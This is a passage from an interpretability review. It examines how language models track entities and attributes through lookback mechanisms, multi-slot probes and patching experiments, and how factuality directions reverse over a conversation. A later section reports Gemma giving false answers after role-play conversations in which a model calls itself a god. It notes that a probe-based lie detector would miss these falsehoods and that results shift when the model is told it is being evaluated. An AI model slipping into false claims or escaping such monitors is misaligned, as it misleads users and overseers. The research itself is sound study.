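A list of two drinks has no middle positions. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone no longer explains the answers. They distinguish three kinds of information that the model might use at the last token to find an answer: the group's place in the list (positional), the word in the question, such as "pen" in "Where is the pen?" (lexical), and a pointer to the answer's own token (reflexive).

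These normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts in which they don't:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Bottle in C | Pen in A | Ball in Q | Rock in N | Where is the rock? |
| Other text | Bottle in Q | Ball in A | Pen in C | Rock in N | Where is the pen? |

They ran the model on the other text, saved the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original run. If the vector carries "third group", the model should now answer Q. If it carries "pen", the answer should be A, because that is where the original text puts the pen. If it carries a pointer to box C, the answer should be C. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays N.

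In lists of 20 groups, the model mostly gave the positional answer when the patched vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% of the time when it pointed to the middle. Many of the answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups near the position the vector pointed to, so the vector may store position only approximately, as "around tenth" rather than "tenth".

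In the middle of the list, the model instead relies mostly on the lexical and reflexive kinds of information. Which one matters more depends on where the answer stands within its group. In "The coffee is in Box Z", the lexical route can't answer a question about Box Z, because it would need the letter Z at the token "coffee", before the model has read Z. But the model can carry a pointer to "coffee" forward to "Z" when it first reads the sentence. The "Z" in the question can then retrieve that pointer and pass it to the last token. As this reasoning predicts, the reflexive kind was more important when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical kind when it came last. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle of a group of three.

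A pointer to box C is hard to tell apart from the answer "C" itself, since patching either one gives the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an answer that didn't appear in the original text. At the same layer, the model didn't give that answer, which makes sense if the patch contained a pointer to something missing from the text. One layer later it did give the answer, so by then the vector contained the word.

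The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of those models showed it on all ten tasks the researchers tried.

They also combined the three mechanisms in a formula. Suppose the patched vector's positional, lexical and reflexive information points to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

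The first term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fitted weight to a single group and nothing to the rest. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B and compared the predicted probabilities with the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Version of the formula | Similarity |
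|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94–0.96 |
| Bell curve only | 0.69–0.84 |
| Exact position only | 0.42–0.46 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |

The ranges cover the three places an answer can have in its group. The 95% agreement reported in the abstract measures how well the formula predicts probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, not the share of individual answers it predicts. The paper also emphasises the contrast with exact position, which on average scores worse than equal probabilities because it puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for near misses. A positional mechanism with some blur is a fairer comparison, and it does much better, though still clearly worse than the full formula.

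Longer texts made the positional information less precise. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of a long text.

### Independent changes without a divided vector

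A researcher can change a token's tag and leave its content alone, or the reverse. This supports some separation within the vector, but the tag and the content need not be at right angles. Suppose the content is stored along (1, 0) and the tag along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Content of strength 3 and a tag of strength 2 give the vector (5, 2). Raising the tag to 3 gives (6, 3). A head that reads the second number gets the tag, and a head that subtracts the second number from the first gets the content, which is 3 in both cases. Swapping tags would work perfectly in this model, even though changing the tag also changes the vector's projection onto the content direction. Feng and Steinhardt show that the answers of the models they tested behave as if tags and contents were added together, and the two can be recovered from a sum at any angle, as long as their directions don't lie on the same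 line.

Tags and contents also may not account for the whole vector. These experiments measured which city, drink or box a model named. They did not test whether swapping tags preserved the text's style or topic, or assign any role to the remaining dimensions.

In a lookback, part of the context also stays at earlier tokens until the model retrieves it. In the story about Bob and Carla, the last token holds "first drink" for about 20 layers while the word "beer" stays at its own token. Dividing up the last token's vector in those layers would not reveal a part that holds Bob's drink, although the model is about to output it. The ordering IDs count from the beginning of the text, unlike Bogdan and Lindsey's slots, which are relative to the current token.

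### A perfect score without attention

Exchanging tags can work even in a network that has no attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The training sequences used arbitrary tokens in place of these words and paired them differently each time, so a network couldn't memorise who was tall. Li and Webb estimated the tags from averages, exchanged them and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts where the answer switches to the other attribute.

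In a transformer, the flip rate depended on the training data. It was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when each token appeared in only one of those roles during training. With only five different tokens, it was 23%. Ordinary text is closer to the one-role condition, since "Alice" is nearly always an entity and "friendly" nearly always an attribute. The results from these small networks therefore don't show that training on ordinary text produces tags, and evidence for that has to come from pretrained models.

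Li and Webb found a similar dependence in another task, where the network is given a pattern such as "dog cat cat" and has to complete "sun moon" with "moon". With 200 training examples the flip rate was near zero, but those networks hadn't learned to solve new prompts, so we can learn little from that result. Among networks that did solve new prompts, those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had a flip rate of 5% after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten. The ten patterns were also longer, so the number of patterns may not be the only cause. Networks with small vocabularies also eventually reached high flip rates if training continued long after they had learned the task.

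The network without attention was a plain MLP that received all the tokens as one long vector. Its flip rate on the binding task was also 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than network design. That seems fair for sequences of five tokens, but results from an MLP with a fixed number of inputs provide little evidence about how a model could handle a long text.

The MLP has no queries, keys or values, so it can't perform a lookback, and Li and Webb don't know how it solves the task. So two networks can have the same perfect patching score but work in different ways. Tracing the path adds predictions about which tokens the information passes through and in which layers, and each prediction can fail separately. Researchers can also test a path by blocking it in an otherwise normal run. A patch may activate a path that the model doesn't normally use, but if blocking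 a path ruins the answer, the model probably needed it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention between tokens while a model answered questions such as which box the medicine is in. In layers 11 to 16, they stopped the last token from attending to "medicine" in the question, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked attention to the token after "medicine", accuracy fell to 8%. Blocking attention only to that following token lowered accuracy by one percentage point, so most of the information normally comes from "medicine" itself.

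They then blocked the preceding step, in which attention carries information from the list to the word in the question. When the answer came first in its group, the model should depend on the reflexive pointer, which attention has to copy from the word's earlier mention. Blocking attention to that mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in its group, the lexical route should require only the word in the question at this stage. Accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention to every entity in the list at every layer.

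## A complete case: two entities on one token

When a text describes Alice and then Bob, a model copies some information about Alice onto the tokens about Bob. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey used both probes and interventions to investigate whether the model stores this copy separately from the information about Bob, and what it uses the copy for.

### Several probes and a router

The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Every character has one of 15 traits, which the description conveys indirectly, such as by mentioning that someone wakes at dawn without an alarm. Four sentences in each character's description end with a period, so each prompt contains 32 such periods. The researchers ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the layer 45 residual stream vector at each of these periods.

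An ordinary probe gives one answer per vector. At a period in Bob's description, it can give Bob's trait or Alice's, but not both unless they are the same. A multi-slot probe has several classifiers, called slots, and a router that picks among them based on the token's position and which character the question is about.

One slot came to handle the character the text is currently describing, and another came to handle the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The router sends a question about Alice to the prior-entity slot on Bob's tokens, and a question about Bob to the same slot on Carol's tokens, so a single set of weights has to work for whichever character came just before the current one.

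The table shows how accuracy depends on the number of slots. Random guessing among 15 traits would score about 7%.

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50.8% | 50.2% |

The percentages are averages over all characters described so far, and most errors involve characters described further back. Adding a second slot gives by far the largest gain in all three models. A third slot helps with more distant characters, especially the first one in the list. Bogdan and Lindsey used four slots for the main analysis because the result was easier to read, although five were slightly more accurate.

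The router might have forced the data into this pattern. To check, the researchers also trained a separate classifier for every combination of token position and character described so far, 144 in all, with no shared weights. These classifiers had a lower average accuracy, 50.3%, but the pattern was much the same. They were most accurate for the current character, next most accurate for the previous one, and poor for most earlier characters.

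The four-sentence descriptions also help rule out the simpler account that the second slot just holds the previous sentence. By Bob's third sentence, the previous sentence is also about Bob, yet Alice's trait is still readable.

A harder objection is that the probe may detect Alice's vocabulary rather than a record of her trait. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of context-independent word vectors reproduced some published evidence that a model represents emotion concepts, even after texts naming the emotion were removed. Such averages could explain why a trait is readable at all, but they can't easily explain the two slots, because a plain average would store Alice's and Bob's words along the same directions without recording whose they were.

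### How separate the slots are

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of 0.11. If the model used the same direction for "tall" whichever character was tall, the correlation would be close to 1. Treated as a cosine, 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the slots are nearly perpendicular. Random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the slots are still slightly more alike than they would be by chance.

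Bogdan and Lindsey also compared which traits are similar to each other within each slot. "Brave" and "strong", for example, might be close together in one slot and far apart in the other. The correlation between the two slots' patterns of similarity was 0.34. If the model had simply rotated the whole set of traits into a new subspace, the similarities would be unchanged and the correlation would be near 1. Noise in the weights could explain some of the gap, but the copy seems to be a changed version of the original.

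Both figures come from probe weights, which needn't point in the directions the model uses to store the information. Suppose a model stores Bob's trait along (1, 0, 1) and Alice's along (0, 1, 1), which are 60 degrees apart. If unrelated information makes the third number vary a lot, the best probes give that number no weight and use (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles.

How a probe is trained also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, tend to pick out features that don't change the model's output when researchers intervene on them. One of its tests uses the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answer there, so if a probe's direction has no effect, the fault lies with the probe. A safer comparison between the slots would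 use average vectors for each trait, which Bogdan and Lindsey computed for one of their later experiments.

### Slots in a dialogue

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a model keeps a permanent compartment each for the user and the assistant, using prompts in which the two take turns describing characters. They found the same current-entity and prior-entity slots as before, assigned by turn rather than by speaker. The character in the assistant's latest description is in the current-entity slot during that turn and in the prior-entity slot during the user's next one.

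With five slots, the probe also found a slot for earlier characters that the same speaker had described. This slot is relative too, because "same speaker" means the user on the user's turns and the assistant on the assistant's turns. Characters the user described remained slightly easier to read later, and the researchers suggest this may come from training the assistant to respond to the user.

In another version, the user and the assistant each described themselves once, in the first person. Accuracy and the choice of slots hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Qwen3-235B showed no special treatment of self-descriptions either.

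Emotions seem to work similarly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of the present speaker's emotion and of the other speaker's, and that the present-speaker directions overlap with directions taken from third-person stories.

None of this rules out a fixed mark for authorship. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a test for one, in which the model is given the same message as its own, as the user's and as a system instruction. If the model adds a mark to its own messages, the vectors for the user and system versions should be close together, and those for the assistant version should be farther away. A model could add such a mark to every token it writes and still keep the current character's trait in the same slot on both speakers' turns.

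### Four questions about the same copy

To find out what the model does with the copy, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists of six characters, with one short sentence and one trait for each. In their example, Zed (strong) comes first, followed by Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David (brave) and Elaine (organized). They asked four kinds of question, with 200 prompts for each, and changed the information about the previous character on the tokens that came after it:

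| Question | Change on the later tokens | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Alice now seems to come before David, not Bob | Shifts from Bob towards David |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | The character before Bob now seems uncool | Shifts towards "yes" |
| Is anyone tall? | The character before Bob now seems tall | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | The tall character now seems to come before David | Almost none |

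For the question about who came after Alice, the researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David comes after Alice. At every layer, they patched the vectors from all the tokens of Bob's and David's sentences in this list into the original run. Bob is still third and David still fifth, with the same traits, so the patched vectors differ from the originals only because of the preceding text.

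The patch raised the score for "David" and lowered the score for "Bob". Patching only the keys had a larger effect than patching only the values. Keys determine where attention reads, so this fits a mechanism like the lookbacks in the previous section. In such a mechanism, the question about Alice matches a mark indicating that the preceding entity was Alice, and attention then reads the name at that place.

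The question about opposite traits needed a different method. Suppose the researchers had patched Bob's tokens from a text in which the previous character was uncool. The model might already have noticed the conflict in that text, and the patch would have carried the conclusion along with the trait. They therefore added a steering vector to the original run instead. From 1,000 lists with random traits, they computed $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$, the average vector at a trait word when the preceding character has trait $x$. The traits of the current characters vary at random and average out. At the word "cool", they added

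$$\Delta = 0.1 \times \left(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\right)$$

which takes away some of "the previous character is tall" and puts in some of "the previous character is uncool".

Adding this vector to the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and adding the reverse vector made it less likely to. Adding the first vector to the keys and values had no such effect. An MLP works on one token at a time, so it can compare Alice's trait with Bob's only if the same vector contains both. This comparison therefore requires a copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens.

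The reverse vector is an important control because reversing a vector should reverse its effect. The effect of the prior-entity vector did change sign. But when the researchers steered the information about Alice on her own tokens, both directions made "yes" more likely, which suggests general damage. They did not compare the prior-entity vector with random vectors of the same strength. The lack of an effect on keys and values is weaker evidence than the effect on MLPs. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which edits queries and keys in the same way, notes that directions based on averages can underestimate a mechanism if the information is stored nonlinearly or changes between layers.

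As a side effect, stronger steering made the model report that Bob's trait was unknown. If the two slots were completely separate, adding more to one shouldn't erase the other. This could happen because the slots overlap, or because normalisation shrinks the rest of a vector when one part grows, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Readable but not used

The other two questions are about plain facts. In one experiment's original list, Alice is funny and no one is tall, so the model should answer that no tall character exists. In the second list, Alice is tall. Patching Alice's tokens from the second list made the model answer "yes". Patching Bob's tokens, which carry the copy, had almost no effect.

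A backup route is unlikely to explain this result. When researchers remove information and the output doesn't change, the model may still get that information from elsewhere. Here they added information that the original list lacked, so even a single trace of "tall" in a place the model uses should have pushed the answer towards "yes".

For the question about the tall character's name, the researchers swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens moved the answer from Alice to Carol, but patching Bob's and David's tokens did not. The second result is less conclusive, because Alice's own tokens still encode that she is tall and may have outweighed the copy. In another experiment, which the paper mentions only briefly, the model had to recite the whole list, and steering the copies again made no difference.

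The copy on Bob's tokens is therefore available throughout, but the model uses it only for some questions. A researcher who ran only the probe would have expected the copy to affect answers to plain questions too, and one who tested only plain questions might have concluded that the model never uses it.

A similar gap appears in small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, which have to match each closing bracket to the right opening one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance on the harder test sets. Performance depended instead on attention to the most recent unclosed bracket. However, interventions on queries and keys suggested that the directions that had seemed unused helped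 to guide attention, so whether a direction appears unused can depend on where a researcher intervenes.

Whether changing a representation affects the output can also depend on the layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a model discusses planning research with a partner whose expertise it has to infer. A probe can read the partner's level of expertise in early layers, but changing it affects the output only past the middle of the network. Bogdan and Lindsey patched every layer, so a badly chosen layer can't explain why their patches failed.

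*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a paper at ICML 2026, provides some independent support for the idea that models answer factual questions from the original tokens. It finds that models don't update a running picture of the world as they read. According to its abstract, they retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tested more directly whether later tokens can stand in for the original ones. It blocked the last token's attention to an entity's name and checked whether the model could still produce the name from the surrounding words. The model generally couldn't, except when those words gave a factually correct description closely associated with the entity. An invented trait such as Alice's height doesn't fit that exception. Blocking attention to Alice's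 tokens in the same way would show whether the model can use the copy on Bob's tokens when it has no alternative.

### Two bindings on one word

If a token has separate slots for two characters, a model might be able to attach two people to one object. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "food".

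By the time the model reads "food", it has seen both people and both verbs, and "food" is the first token where it can connect either person to the object. The two control wordings remove this pressure:

- In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- In the flipped version, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so each name can carry its own connection to the object.

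The test had 100 variations with four questions each. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance on the original wording, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed too. Most models were almost perfect on the separated version and did much better on the flipped version than on the original.

Chance is 50% because there are two objects, but a score of 75% isn't a success, since a model can reach it by attaching only the nearest person to each object. Such a model represents "Bob consumes food" and "Alice consumes drinks", but not who prepares them. It answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on both questions about preparing, so on average it gets three out of four right.

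A perfect score would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Each person prepares one thing and consumes the other, so a model that has stored that Alice consumes drinks can infer that she prepares food. It would then answer all four questions correctly with only one person attached to each object.

The failures may also come from unfamiliar wording rather than storage. People rarely write sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", so models have seen few examples, while both control wordings are ordinary English. A better control would be an equally rare construction that doesn't require two connections on one token.

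Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). Both models now have successors, such as Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), so the results don't describe the current frontier. The researchers saw only the two models' answers, not their internal vectors. They suggest three ways the models might succeed. The vector at "food" could contain a combined code for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", or it could have two slots, each with a person and a verb. Or the model could move one of the connections to the next token, such as the period. The answers don't show which of these is more likely.

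### Neighbouring results since the study

No independent replication of the slots seems to have appeared, but two later studies test related claims.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." He took the difference between the model's vectors at the end of a question about Alice and at the end of a question about Bob, and averaged it over many lists. Adding this average difference to a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model give the answer from the second fact. In lists of four facts, such edits produced the intended answer 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model, while random vectors of the same length almost never did.

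Zhou's most relevant test distinguishes the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about Carol, the vector was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts in at least 96% of cases in every model, so it reflected the order of facts rather than names.

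In Bogdan and Lindsey's main experiments, every character has a different description, so the experiments can't distinguish a slot for the previous character from a slot for the previous description. The prior-entity slot might really be a slot for the previous description. Zhou's result doesn't establish this, because he looked at vectors after a question rather than inside the list. A list in which two characters share a description would test it.

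In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of who did what to whom in three models. A linear probe on the full residual stream could identify these roles almost perfectly, such as whether the doctor or the nurse had done the treating. A probe restricted to the J-space, the region of directions that make a model more likely to produce particular words, did worse than one restricted to a random subspace of the same size. The J-space therefore lacked role information that was available in the full vector.

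The steering experiment by Dawlah and colleagues includes the controls that the experiment on opposite traits lacks. They compared a push along the role direction with pushes of equal strength along a random direction, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and the direction of a person who isn't in the sentence. The push along the role direction changed two of the models' reports about roles, but it did no better than the controls on the measure they designed to detect a change in binding. Without the controls, the effect on the reports could have been mistaken for an effect on binding.

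### The slots and the five questions

Availability is the best-supported part of the case, though Bogdan and Lindsey measured it at periods in long descriptions, in one layer of the main model. A period is a natural place for a model to combine information from a sentence, and the arrangement could differ mid-sentence. Their interventions used short lists and other tokens, such as the word "cool". They infer from the earlier probes that Alice's trait is readable at those tokens too.

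The low correlation does not prove that the slots are separate. The traits were assigned at random, and with such balanced data a joint code for every pair of traits would also give perpendicular probes. Separate codes for 15 current and 15 prior traits need 14 + 14 = 28 dimensions, whereas a joint code needs 15 × 15 − 1 = 224, and a vector in a model of this size is large enough for either. Counting the dimensions while varying one trait at a time would help distinguish the two.

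The steering result is some evidence for separate codes. That experiment's lists drew on 40 traits. In a joint code with all pairs equally far apart, a direction averaged over Bob's 40 possible traits would cover only a fortieth of the distance to the right new pair. The patches can't distinguish the two kinds of code, because they replaced whole vectors and would have worked with either.

The model clearly uses information about the previous character, but the study doesn't show that this information comes from the slots the probe found. Patching only the subspace that the prior-entity classifier reads would test this. In addition, the probe was trained on traits, while the question about who came after Alice depends on a name.

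The path is only partly known. The larger effect of the keys suggests that attention matches on the mark left by the previous character, and the steering experiment suggests that MLPs compare the two traits. Bogdan and Lindsey don't identify the heads that write the copy or the ones that later match on it.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared in both formats and in all three models probed. The remaining slots are less stable. The smallest model had none beyond the main two, Qwen and Llama organised the others differently in dialogues, and the clean pattern did not hold when one turn described several characters. Eight characters are also too few to show what the extra slots are for. A slot that seems to hold "the first character" in such a list might hold "anyone mentioned much earlier" in a novel.

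## Checking whether the parts stay the same when the context changes

A part that a researcher finds in one kind of text may be missing from another, or may hold something else there. It may even change within one conversation. To find out, a researcher can fit the part on one kind of context and then keep it fixed:

1. Fit a subspace and a probe on one kind of context, such as short questions with nothing before them.
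2. Apply the same probe, without retraining it, to other kinds of context and to later points in the same conversation.
3. In each new context, train a second probe inside the old subspace and a third on the whole vector.
4. Patch or steer the old subspace in each context, and compare the effects on the output.

The third step is necessary because the old probe can fail for different reasons. In the four-number example, the speaker part is (4, 0) for Alice and (0, 2) for Bob, so "third number minus fourth" gives 4 for Alice and −2 for Bob. Suppose that later in a conversation the model stores Alice as (0, 2) and Bob as (4, 0). The probe now gets every speaker wrong, although the model still stores the speaker in the same plane, just with a different code. If the speaker had moved to other dimensions, the old probe would be right about half the time by chance.

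| Old probe | New probe, old subspace | New probe, whole vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Same part, same code |
| Fails | Works | Works | Same part, new code |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The information has moved |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No linear probe can read it here |

A probe that is wrong nearly every time is therefore more informative than one at chance, because it still separates the two cases.

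### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a direction for factuality in this way, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and made "yes" the right answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. Their "margin" is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

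In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two false answers. The margin for new science questions became negative, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. Perhaps the probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that separates true from false in both.

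They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin for general questions was still positive, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic had become negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

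| Questions about | Correct with no conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The general questions serve as a control. If a long or strange conversation had made the probe stop working, it would have failed on these questions too. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these conversations, so some of its stability on them comes from that selection. But the selection doesn't explain why the results on the other questions reversed.

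The reversal also occurred in a conversation that Gemma itself took part in. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another test, after the chakras conversation, a user told the model that it was being evaluated. The model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin then recovered substantially, but not completely. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion one changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly for the researchers to use it in the main experiments.

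When the user asked for a story and the model supplied one, the margin changed much less than it did in the conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts most when the context casts it in a role, and less when the context is openly fiction. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't isolate it, since the stories and conversations also differ in content and format. A cleaner test would present the same claims twice, once as the assistant's own and once as a character's in a story.

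### What a reversal says about the part

These results are a reason not to label a direction "factual" and trust the label for a whole conversation. A lie detector built on this direction would have classified false claims about chakras as true.

These results are much weaker evidence against fixed parts. At the end of the chakras conversation, one direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it separated the answers about chakras in the opposite order. This could happen if the direction always represents something like "a claim that the current speaker would stand by". Such claims are usually true when the speaker is an ordinary assistant, but some are false when the assistant has declared itself a god. Opposite day wouldn't distinguish this direction from one that represents truth, because a speaker who gives false answers as part of a game doesn't stand by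 them. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

The study doesn't show whether the true answers about chakras were still readable along some other direction, because testing this would require new probes trained after the conversation. It also covered only one direction per concept, so it provides no evidence about how separate that direction is from the rest of the vector. A fixed probe can seem to fail because the text has moved on to another character, as with Bogdan and Lindsey's slots.

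The steering experiment used a different direction, which predicts whether the answer should be "Yes" at the token before the answer. With no conversation, adding it made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it to questions about chakras made the model say "no" more often. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed roughly the same.

A change of label alone doesn't easily explain the chakras result. A direction that always meant "answer yes" should push towards "yes" in every context. Later layers may have used the direction differently after the conversation, or it may stand for something that only coincided with "yes" in the training questions. The experiment didn't include random vectors of the same length, which would have helped rule out general disruption as the cause. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the factuality direction from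 the main experiments, since that direction came from a later token.

### New arrangements from context alone

Gemma could already separate true from false before the conversations began. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, "In-Context Learning of Representations") asked whether a context can create an arrangement that the model has never seen. (This is not the team that proposed the causal inner product.) They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. Llama-3.1-8B then read a long random walk through the grid, in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before.

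For each word, the researchers averaged the residual stream vectors over its recent occurrences and applied PCA to the averages. Once the walk was long enough, a plot of the first two components at layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. They found similar results for a ring and a honeycomb. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other around layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

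Another experiment is more relevant to whether the parts are separate. Engels and colleagues had found that the days of the week normally form a circle in the model's vectors. Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order and gave the model examples of the new neighbours. The usual circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order, so it seems to have added a structure without erasing the old one. The informative result is that each ring was visible in its own pair of components. The right angle between the two planes isn't a finding, because PCA always produces orthogonal components.

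### Mechanism or by-product?

The plots don't show whether the model uses the grid to predict the next word, but Park and colleagues think it does. They measured the "Dirichlet energy", the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, and found that it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. This suggested to them that the model first learns the structure and then uses it.

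Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so the model can find an earlier "apple" and copy the word that came after it. Two types of attention head can do this together. Previous-token heads record at each position which word came just before. Induction heads use these records to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Arditi switched off heads of each type and measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words:

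| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid next word |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| 32 random heads | About 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | About 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 30% |

The grid stayed visible without the 32 induction heads but disappeared without the 32 previous-token heads. Arditi concludes that the grid is probably a by-product of the previous-token heads. These heads add some information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour.

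Mixing each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors is enough to produce the geometry. For example, 16 words in a ring could start with vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. If we add half of each neighbour's original vector to each word's own, adjacent words have a cosine of 0.67, words two steps apart have a cosine of 0.17, and all other pairs stay at right angles. The vectors then reflect the ring, although no step infers that the words form one. Arditi did the same with random vectors on the grid, and one round of mixing produced a grid in the PCA plot.

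This toy model leaves out the way real heads transform what they copy and the many layers that follow. It also doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens, although previous-token heads are active from the start.

In the replication *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tested whether the model needs the subspace that contains the grid. Removing three directions that captured most of it lowered the probability of a valid next word from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the subspace and also switching off the copying heads did more damage than doing either alone. Ransome infers that the geometry is part of how those heads help with the task.

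The random control is too weak to support that conclusion. The three removed directions are among those that best distinguish the 16 words, and a copying circuit has to recognise the current word before it can look for earlier occurrences. Removing those directions could therefore impair copying even if the model never uses the grid. A fairer control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't encode their positions on the grid.

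The replication also provides more direct evidence on whether the parts are fixed. Different walks gave very similar planes when the same words stayed in the same places on the graph. The planes were barely aligned when those words moved to new places, and almost unrelated when the words were new. So the model doesn't appear to have a permanent part for "the graph in this context". This makes sense if previous-token heads create the geometry, because the plane then depends on the words' vectors and on which words are neighbours. The geometry is orderly in every context, but a subspace fitted to one graph would be little use for another.

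### Two graphs at once

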